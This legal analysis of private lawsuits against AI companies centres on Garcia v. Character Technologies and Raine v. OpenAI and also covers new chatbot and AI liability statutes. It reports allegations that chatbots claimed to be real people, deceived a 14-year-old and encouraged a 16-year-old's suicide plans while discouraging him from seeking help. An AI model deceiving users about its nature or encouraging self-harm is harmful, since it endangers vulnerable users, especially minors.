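# Private lawsuits against AI companies under existing law: chatbot deaths and hiring bias

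## What people harmed by AI can already sue for, and what new laws would add

In a private lawsuit over AI, an injured person, rather than a government, asks a court to make an AI company pay for harm or change its conduct. Most of those filed in US courts so far rely on existing law, meaning general law not written for AI: product liability, negligence, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law. The defendant may be a developer, which builds the AI system, or a deployer, the company or employer that uses it.

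In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The early dispute was over whether a chatbot is a product or protected speech. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, now coordinated with other ChatGPT cases in California, parents sued over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. The hard question there is whether a chatbot can be the legal cause of a death. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers, raising the question of whether a software vendor is liable for hiring bias.

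All three plaintiffs brought their suits without an AI statute. Whether existing law is adequate for people like them is disputed. Some legislatures have created a new private right of action, which lets an injured person sue. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, has asked whether the liability rules that already govern AI are sufficient or whether its challenges call for new laws. The answer depends more on what plaintiffs have to prove than on whether they can file a suit.

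### What a plaintiff has to prove

Strict product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, however careful the company was. The plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused the injury. The chatbot cases involve two kinds of defect, design defects and failures to warn. A design defect is a danger built into every copy. In California, a plaintiff can prove one by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The plaintiff can also show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Weighing them usually means comparing the design with a safer one the company could have used, which for a chatbot might be a version that ends a conversation when a user describes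 a plan for suicide. A company fails to warn when it does not give adequate notice of a danger that it knew or should have known about and that ordinary users would not see.

Negligence turns on the company's conduct instead of the product's condition. It has four elements:

- **Duty:** the law obliged the defendant to take reasonable care towards people in the plaintiff's position.
- **Breach:** the defendant did less than a reasonably careful company would have done.
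- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable enough result for the law to hold the company responsible.
- **Damage:** the plaintiff suffered an actual injury. A near miss gives no claim.

Plaintiffs tend to plead both strict liability and negligence, because a judge who won't treat software as a product may still find that its maker owed users reasonable care.

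Disparate impact, the legal theory used in *Mobley*, is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, without proof that anyone meant to discriminate. Suppose an automated screen passes 60 of 100 applicants under 40 and 30 of 100 applicants aged 40 or over. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 for race and sex, a pass rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's is evidence of adverse impact. Here the older applicants' rate is only half the younger applicants'. The strength of the evidence also depends on sample size. With 100 people in each group, the gap is more than four standard errors wide, so chance is an implausible explanation. If the screen had passed 6 of 10 younger applicants and 3 of 10 older ones, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain the gap.

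A plaintiff with strong statistics must still tie the gap to a particular practice, which the employer can then defend. In race and sex cases, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The defense is easier in age cases, where the employer must show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### How far a suit gets

A suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts the plaintiff alleges and the laws the plaintiff says the defendant broke. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss (in California's state courts, a demurrer). The judge rules on it before anyone has testified, assuming the alleged facts are true and deciding only whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim. So a judge who lets a case against an AI company go forward has ruled that the legal theory could work on those facts, but has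 not found that the facts are true or that the company is liable.

In discovery, which comes next, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This is a large part of what people suing AI companies gain by surviving the motion, because the defendant has the internal safety tests and the records of what its engineers argued about and who was screened out. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants before trial if the evidence permits only one result. Any remaining claims go to trial and perhaps to appeal.

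In a group suit, a judge must also decide whether the claims are alike enough to proceed together. A class action binds everyone in a defined class, though members may opt out if the suit seeks damages. A collective action, the form used for federal age-discrimination group claims, covers only the people who choose to join.

The parties can settle at any stage, and most civil suits end before trial. A trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss does not bind other judges. Binding precedent comes from appeals courts, so a case that settles before an appeal leaves none for others to rely on.

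### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, shields online services from liability for content that others provide. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but not the forum. To qualify, a company must show that it runs an online service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of content, and that someone else provided that content.

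Chatbot replies don't easily meet Section 230's requirement that the content come from someone else. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the content. Users don't write the sentences in a ChatGPT reply, so on that reading, the company whose model generated them is at least partly responsible for them and isn't protected. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in 2023 during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have taken the same view. The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230.

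The contrary argument is that an AI company resembles a search engine assembling snippets, because its model's output derives from text other people wrote and responds to a user's prompt. Courts have protected services that process third-party material with neutral tools, but not those that contribute materially to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot's summary of a defamatory news article is fairly close to a search result, but advice on suicide composed for one teenager during a long conversation is much less like one.

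Plaintiffs can also avoid the statute by claiming that a company designed its product badly, because such a claim is about the company's own choices, no matter who supplied the words. The federal appeals court that covers California allowed such a claim in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was travelling.

### What the new statutes change

California's SB 243, a 2025 law in force since January 2026, creates a private right of action. It requires disclosures, a safety protocol and safeguards for minors for companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing social relationship with the user. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* lets anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Because the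 statute sets out the duties, a plaintiff must still prove injury and causation, but not that a chatbot is a product or that its operator owed anyone a duty.

The $1,000 minimum means little to a bereaved family, but it helps people with small losses, and the fee provision makes it easier for them to find a lawyer. The damages clause has no rule for counting violations, so a missing notice might count once per user or once per conversation. It is also uncertain which chatbots the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that coverage may depend on subjective judgments, such as whether repeated exchanges with a customer are "sustained", and is least certain for makers of general-purpose chatbots. The teenagers in *Garcia* and *Raine* both died before the law took effect. California has since gone further. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong,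 2026) describes SB 1119, signed on September 10, 2026, which requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors.

California's AB 316 removes one defence to a lawsuit but creates no right to sue. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, as a chatbot company would want to do anyway. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and says it applies from January 1, 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from the state's labour federation and opposition from the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group.

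Connecticut adopted a similar rule for employment in SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in late May 2026. Employers may not cite their use of automated decision tools as a defence to discrimination claims, according to the CHRO Association, a body of human-resources executives. The law also directs courts to consider any evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. A plaintiff can therefore use an employer's failure to test its software against it. The attorney general enforces the law's separate disclosure duties. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) note that the employment obligations apply only to systems deployed on or after October 1, 2027.

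Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new AI law, SB 26-189. In May 2026 the state repealed its 2024 AI Act and replaced it with this narrower law, which covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). After an adverse decision, people can request the personal data behind it, correction of errors and, where commercially reasonable, human review, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026).

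If an automated screen rejects a job applicant in Denver in 2027 and her request for human review gets no reply, she can complain to the attorney general, but she cannot sue over the lack of a reply. The company will usually have 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general can take action, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. She could still bring a discrimination claim under existing law, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that Colorado's new act divides liability between developer and deployer by relative fault. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that individual Coloradans cannot sue companies for violating their rights under the act.

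In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, as KSBY reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). But injured people have no say in which cases an attorney general brings or when to settle them.

### The federal proposals

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, and contract terms waiving that right would be unenforceable. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused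 it. The Act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

The AI LEAD Act would change what plaintiffs must prove less than its supporters' language suggests. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, says in its *AI LEAD Act* summary that a plaintiff bringing a design claim must prove that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care, which is close to ordinary negligence. Plaintiffs would gain certainty that an AI system counts as a product. PolicyRisk lists the bill only as introduced, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

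Two proposals from late 2026 address a different kind of harm, the harm AI systems cause to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft released on December 2, 2026, would impose federal safety requirements on the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill's liability clause as holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

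That wording fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer system much better than it fits a chatbot user's suicide, because the user is not obviously a third party. A family suing over such a death might gain nothing from it. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. State legislatures could still act before and after then, since Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

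### The case for new rights and the case against

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, Hawley argues for the AI LEAD Act by saying that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car and should be able to sue the maker of a defective AI. The comparison is strongest as a complaint about legal uncertainty. No one has to litigate whether a toy car is a product, but a family suing over a chatbot may spend a year or more on that question before discovery starts, and the next family may have to argue it again before a different judge. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has written a model bill that would treat the developer as the manufacturer and give courts set factors for deciding whether an AI model is defective, including human control mechanisms and testing before release.

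Cost is a separate problem. Proving that a safer design was possible takes expert witnesses and access to the developer's records, and a plaintiff with a modest injury cannot pay for either. Fee-shifting and minimum damages help. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, wants Congress to require developers to test for emergent capabilities and to monitor and report harms after release, which would also help by creating records that plaintiffs could use.

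Supporters of new rights can also point to settlements. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases against companion-chatbot platforms. Those families may have done well, but their cases will produce no appellate ruling that other plaintiffs can use. Companies could still settle under a new statute, but later plaintiffs would not depend on someone else refusing to settle.

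Some reply that courts will adapt existing law to AI. Judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar argument about the internet in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), saying that general rules of property, contract and tort would serve it better than special rules written by people who did not yet understand it. Liability law did adapt to cars and prescription drugs largely through judges' decisions, but this took decades and required cases that reached appeal.

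Others object that new liability would deter useful products along with dangerous ones. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Fixed damages of $1,000 per user would come to $200 million if a notice were missing for 200,000 users, although SB 243's injury requirement should exclude most users who lost nothing. Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would instead offer developers a conditional shield from liability in return for disclosures about how they train their models (VentureBeat, 2025).

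New statutes can also conflict with one another or with the Constitution. The AI LEAD Act would apply to suits filed after enactment even if the harm occurred earlier, which raises due process concerns, according to another article on Mondaq. Careful drafting could remove that problem and most conflicts between state and federal rules, but not the objection that liability for a chatbot's words burdens speech. Even if Congress declared a chatbot a product, any First Amendment protection for its output would remain. Character Technologies centred its defence in *Garcia* on this First Amendment argument.

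## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether a chatbot is a product or protected speech

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app where people chat with AI versions of fictional characters, celebrities and professionals such as therapists. He died by suicide ten months later, in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to the app, grew withdrawn and fell in love with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, which he messaged moments before his death. In October 2024 she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google had rehired them that August. Character Technologies pointed to its safety features, including suicide-prevention resources that it announced on the day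 she sued, according to WUFT (2025), a Florida public broadcaster.

The defendants moved to dismiss, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of their arguments and dismissed only one of Garcia's claims (*Order*, 2025). She did not decide at this early stage whether the app was defective or caused the death.

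### The First Amendment defence

Character Technologies relied on listeners' rights, the principle that the First Amendment protects people who want to receive speech as well as those who speak. It argued that Character.AI's users have a right to read what the chatbots write, and that the company may assert that right for them. Conway agreed that the company may assert its users' rights. Courts usually let people assert only their own rights, but they make exceptions for sellers when a restriction would affect their customers. She cited a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that barred young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer.

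The users' right helps the company only if the chatbots' output is speech, and Conway was not persuaded that it is. The defendants compared the chatbots to video game characters, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). She wrote that they had not explained how the two were alike, or "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett doubted that a platform makes a human expressive choice when it leaves it to an AI model to identify hateful posts. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked closer to that example "at this stage".

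Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech, which left the defendants free to raise the argument again at summary judgment with evidence about how the company shapes its characters. Some opponents overstated the ruling, including NetChoice, a technology trade association, which described it as a ruling that the First Amendment does not protect AI output.

In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert convincingly criticizes Judge Conway's use of Barrett. Barrett was asking whether a platform had made an editorial choice about other people's posts. Conway had just accepted that the rights at stake belonged to the app's users, and whether a human chose the words matters much less to a reader's right to receive them. Bambauer adds in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that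 a superhero film is still speech even if the studio made it purely to give audiences what they want. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that strung-together words are speech by definition, and that the only reasonable question for the court was who was speaking.

Scholars also disagree about whether AI output is protected speech and, if so, whose speech it is. Salib, a law professor who argues against protection, lists several views. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think the output will often be its creators' speech, while Cass Sunstein attributes it to users. Lawrence Lessig expects ordinary First Amendment doctrine to protect AI output and sees that as a reason to rethink the doctrine. Salib warns that broad protection would put many AI safety rules in constitutional doubt, with dire consequences for lawmaking.

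If Conway had found the output was speech, Garcia would have struggled to win any claim based on what the characters wrote. Courts have repeatedly rejected suits that blame violent games or films for deaths. But companies can be liable for some speech, including defamation. In July 2026 Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI allegedly made about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

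Conway's order does not mention Section 230, so later chatbot companies can still raise it. To use it, the defendants would have had to argue that someone else supplied the chatbots' words. Goldman notes that the listeners' rights argument let them avoid saying whether they were publishers, which kept other defences available.

### The line between design and expression

Florida's highest court has never said whether software is a product for strict liability. Courts elsewhere generally refuse to treat ideas or words as products. They have rejected claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and over a video game that a mother blamed for her son's stabbing. But in 2022 a Florida trial judge ruled that Lyft's app was a product, in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff claimed that the app had distracted the driver, which had nothing to do with any idea the app expressed.

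Conway took the same approach. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". She had little Florida authority for this. The Lyft ruling came from a trial court, and she acknowledged that no judge had adopted the other Florida source she quoted, a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr.

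Under this distinction, missing age checks are a matter of design, because a company decides whether to verify ages before a chatbot writes anything, and adding a check would not change what the characters can say to adults. That alone would not have won Garcia's case. The app was rated 12 and over until August 2024, so a check that enforced the rating would have admitted a 14-year-old. Garcia would have had to show that the company should have set a higher age limit or given minors a safer version, and that this would have made a difference.

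A character's reply is harder to classify. In the last conversation, the Daenerys character asked Sewell to "come home", which he may have taken as encouragement to end his life. A claim that those words caused his death is about expression, so Conway's ruling does not support it as a product claim. But Garcia could also argue that the reply resulted from a design choice. She alleges that the company gave its characters human mannerisms, such as stuttering and appearing to type, and that many of them insisted they were real people. Conway counted the mannerisms as design. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) described chatbots designed to seem human and gain children's trust.

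The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That test is too broad to be useful, because everything a chatbot writes is possible only because of its design. A better test is whether the company could fix the defect without changing what the chatbot says. It could add an age check or a reporting button without doing so, but stopping a character from claiming to be human would change what the character says.

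Goldman rejects the distinction. He argues that an app's design is itself part of the developer's expression, and that nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does. He also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring them. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court weakened that last argument by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The decision concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, so it does not establish that a state could require age checks for a general chatbot.

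Bambauer takes a middle position. She thinks Conway's First Amendment analysis is wrong but says the product ruling "seems correct", because limiting the claims to design avoids the free-speech defences that media companies usually raise. She points out that Conway herself treats chatbot output as expression when she refers to "ideas or expressions within the app".

### Google as the supplier of a model

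Google did not sell the app, so Garcia needed another basis for holding it liable. She alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had built the underlying model while working at Google, which had refused to release their earlier chatbot, LaMDA, on safety and fairness grounds. She also alleged that from May 2023 Google supplied the cloud computing that the app needed to run. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character Technologies' model and rehire its founders. The deal came five months after Sewell's death, so it could not have caused the harm.

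Conway allowed two theories of liability. Under the first, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology as well as computing. Conway noted that Google would not have been liable under this theory if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public.

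Goldman worries that on this reasoning any company that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for whatever they make. He predicts that developers would keep their models to themselves. That overstates the ruling, because a plaintiff would have to show that the model was defective or that its developer was closely involved in the finished app. But a company that licenses a model to thousands of app makers is supplying a component, and Conway did not say what would make a general-purpose model defective. For example, a tendency to agree with users might be harmless in a coding tool but dangerous in a companion chatbot for teenagers.

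The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Conway inferred knowledge from internal Google research on the dangers of its models, including the risk that users would read too much meaning into the models' output. On assistance, she distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold platforms liable for terrorists' use of services open to everyone, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. Both findings depended on the allegations, and evidence could have undermined them. Goldman points out that Google might have shown that it or the startup had dealt with the early concerns.

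### Negligence, warnings and the claim that failed

The defendants argued against the negligence claim that they had no duty to prevent a suicide. Florida law usually imposes that duty only on those with custody of a person, such as a hospital, and Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. But Florida also recognises a duty when someone creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. Conway held that this rule applied to releasing the app, given the allegations that the defendants knew of its dangers. The rule could cover most consumer chatbots.

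On the failure-to-warn claim, the defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's technology. Judge Conway knew of no authority requiring her to allege this. At this stage, it was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. At trial, the company could have asked whether she would ever have seen a warning on an app that only her son used.

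The consumer-protection claim survived because Garcia alleged that the characters had deceived Sewell by insisting they were real. Conway also allowed a claim under a Florida law on simulated sexual activity with children online, and another to recover the value of Sewell's subscription payments and data.

The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and did not let her amend it. In Florida this claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and Sewell interacted with the characters only through a screen. The conduct must also be aimed at the plaintiff or take place in front of her, and Garcia knew nothing of the conversations at the time. Parents whose children use chatbots in private will usually face the same problem.

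### The failed appeal and the settlement

A defendant in federal court normally cannot appeal the denial of a motion to dismiss until the case ends, unless the trial judge certifies that an early appeal on a debatable legal question could speed up the case. Character Technologies asked Conway to certify the speech question. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported the request, warning in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the ruling might otherwise stand for years without review. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also backed an appeal, as did two digital-rights groups, CDT and EFF, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

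Conway declined to consider the outside briefs, calling them unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). In July 2025 she refused to allow an immediate appeal. She said the case would continue even if the company won on the speech question, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). Her reasons were conventional, but her refusal meant that no higher court would review the speech question unless the parties kept litigating.

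A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also agreed to settle four other suits in New York, Colorado and Texas, reports Clare Duffy of CNN, and the terms were not immediately available. The agreements were "in principle" at that point, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*.

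The parties settled before any court could make a binding rule. A ruling on the speech question by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, would have bound every federal trial judge in those states. The product question is harder to resolve because it depends on Florida law, and a federal appeals court can only predict how Florida's Supreme Court would answer it.

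### Arbitration and bankruptcy

Some families first had to fight to have their cases heard in court. In a Texas suit by two families, Google and Character.AI's founders argued that the company's terms of service required private arbitration, even for parents who had never signed them (MLex, *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues*, 2025). A Texas mother who testified to the Senate as Jane Doe said the company relied on a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. She said it then refused to take part in the arbitration it had demanded (Doe, 2025).

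An arbitrator found that the arbitration clause did not cover one child's claims, and in October 2025 a magistrate judge allowed them to resume in court, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). This came more than seven months after Google argued for arbitration, and the family had won only the right to go back to court. If an arbitrator had decided the whole dispute, the result would have bound only the parties. Arbitration is usually confidential, and courts rarely review an arbitrator's legal reasoning, so a finding that a chatbot was defective would have been of little use to other families who sued.

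Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company's finances suggest that lawsuits were not the main cause. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats these figures from 404 Media, which took them from the chief executive's court declaration.

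The company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, and the bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 3 and 4, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court approves those terms, people with unpaid injury claims will generally have to seek payment from whatever money remains in the bankruptcy instead of suing the buyer. A new statutory right to sue would not increase that money. For these plaintiffs, the most valuable part of Conway's order may be the ruling that kept Google in the case.

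### How courts and commentators have used the order

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, cites the order as confirmation that courts are extending the design-based reasoning of the social media addiction cases to AI. The order is weak evidence of this trend, since it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and AI companies are still contesting the point.

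In May 2026 Google asked a federal court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. It argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Neither court appears to have ruled yet. The Florida decision will be the closer test of Conway's ruling, because the judge will probably apply the same state law.

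Garcia's supporters treat the order as evidence that existing law can work. In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design, her lawyer Meetali Jain said the order recognised "a grieving mother's right to access the courts". The group also stressed that AI systems can count as products. Their reading is fair, given how far Garcia got without an AI statute. Jain also said the order "sets a new precedent", which is true only in the loose sense that other plaintiffs can cite it.

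Critics of the suit do not want legislatures to build on it. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues that strict liability assumes courts can weigh all the consequences of imposing it. He thinks it could discourage AI systems whose benefits are large but less visible than their harms. This objection to liability without fault has much less force against Garcia's negligence claim. TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, says in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that AI companies should take deaths linked to chatbots extremely seriously, but that courts should not abandon free-speech principles because of them.

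Doe, whose case most clearly shows the limits of existing law, asked Congress for legislation. Garcia reached discovery within a year of suing, but Doe spent much of that time disputing a contract. State legislatures can do little about this, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration clauses. Congress could exempt claims over chatbot injuries to children from the Act, as it did for sexual harassment claims in 2022.

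## Raine v. OpenAI: whether a chatbot can be held to have caused a death

Adam Raine, a California high school student, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. They allege that the chatbot became their son's closest confidant and encouraged his plans for suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and no court has yet tested either account.

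### What the Raines allege

In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's software scored every message Adam sent for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 of them, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from one conversation into later ones, had recorded that Adam was 16. Yet the Raines allege that no safeguard ever ended a conversation or alerted them.

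They also allege that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. That score supports their claim that the product was defective, but it weakens any claim that OpenAI's systems detected the final danger.

The Raines allege that several features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, were design defects. OpenAI's rules required the model to refuse self-harm requests but also to assume that users meant well, which allegedly kept it from recognising suicide planning. The model had no automatic cut-off for conversations about self-harm, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text. Its memory, human-like manner and tendency to agree with users allegedly encouraged dependence. The Raines blame a rushed launch, alleging that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google event. They also cite OpenAI's later test results,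 in which GPT-4o correctly handled requests for self-harm instructions 100% of the time with single prompts but 73.5% of the time in longer conversations.

The copyright comparison shows that OpenAI could program ChatGPT to refuse a request, but it doesn't show that ending the conversation would have been safer. Software can recognise a request for a named book more easily than it can judge whether someone is in danger, and a user cut off in a crisis may have nobody else to talk to. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT tell suicidal users that it is not human and direct them to a crisis line. Experts on both sides would probably argue at trial about which response protects users best.

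The family's amended complaint in *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, filed in October 2025, includes the clinicians' letter and adds the allegation that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules. The Raines say that in May 2024 the company replaced outright refusal with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

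The timing suggests a link, but a worsening crisis could also have increased Adam's use of ChatGPT. The amended complaint gives two different dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 and February 2025. If the rule ended in May 2024, four months before Adam became a regular user, his parents cannot compare his behaviour with and without it.

The family wants compensation for its own loss and for what Adam suffered before he died, punitive damages, and the return of his subscription fees. The Raines also want an injunction requiring OpenAI to check users' ages, provide parental controls, automatically end conversations about self-harm, alert parents, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Such an order would affect every ChatGPT user and would impose much of what a legislature might require by statute.

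### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam's full chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

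OpenAI also blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to NBC's report of the filing, as quoted by LexisNexis. It cited its terms of use, which require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit self-harm queries, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. The same summary lists comparative fault and Section 230 among the defences. The defendants in *Garcia* had not relied on Section 230, so *Raine* could produce an early ruling on whether it covers a chatbot's replies.

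Misuse is the weakest of these arguments. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had written rules for how ChatGPT should handle conversations about suicide, and its terms prohibited such queries. Both are evidence that it expected them. Comparative fault would usually reduce damages instead of ending the case, and a jury would compare Adam's conduct with that of a reasonably careful 16-year-old.

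The Raines' lawyers called OpenAI's answer disturbing and cited chats that allegedly discouraged Adam from seeking help, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI responds that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats. OpenAI had filed the transcripts under seal, but by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them secret.

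### Suicide as an independent act

The Raines must first show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death. This means it contributed more than trivially, though it need not have been the only cause. The claim fails if he would have died anyway.

Even if ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death, OpenAI can argue that his suicide was a superseding cause, an independent later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Courts have often treated suicide this way because they regard it as the person's own choice. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is not liable for the suicide of someone who understood the act and could have resisted it.

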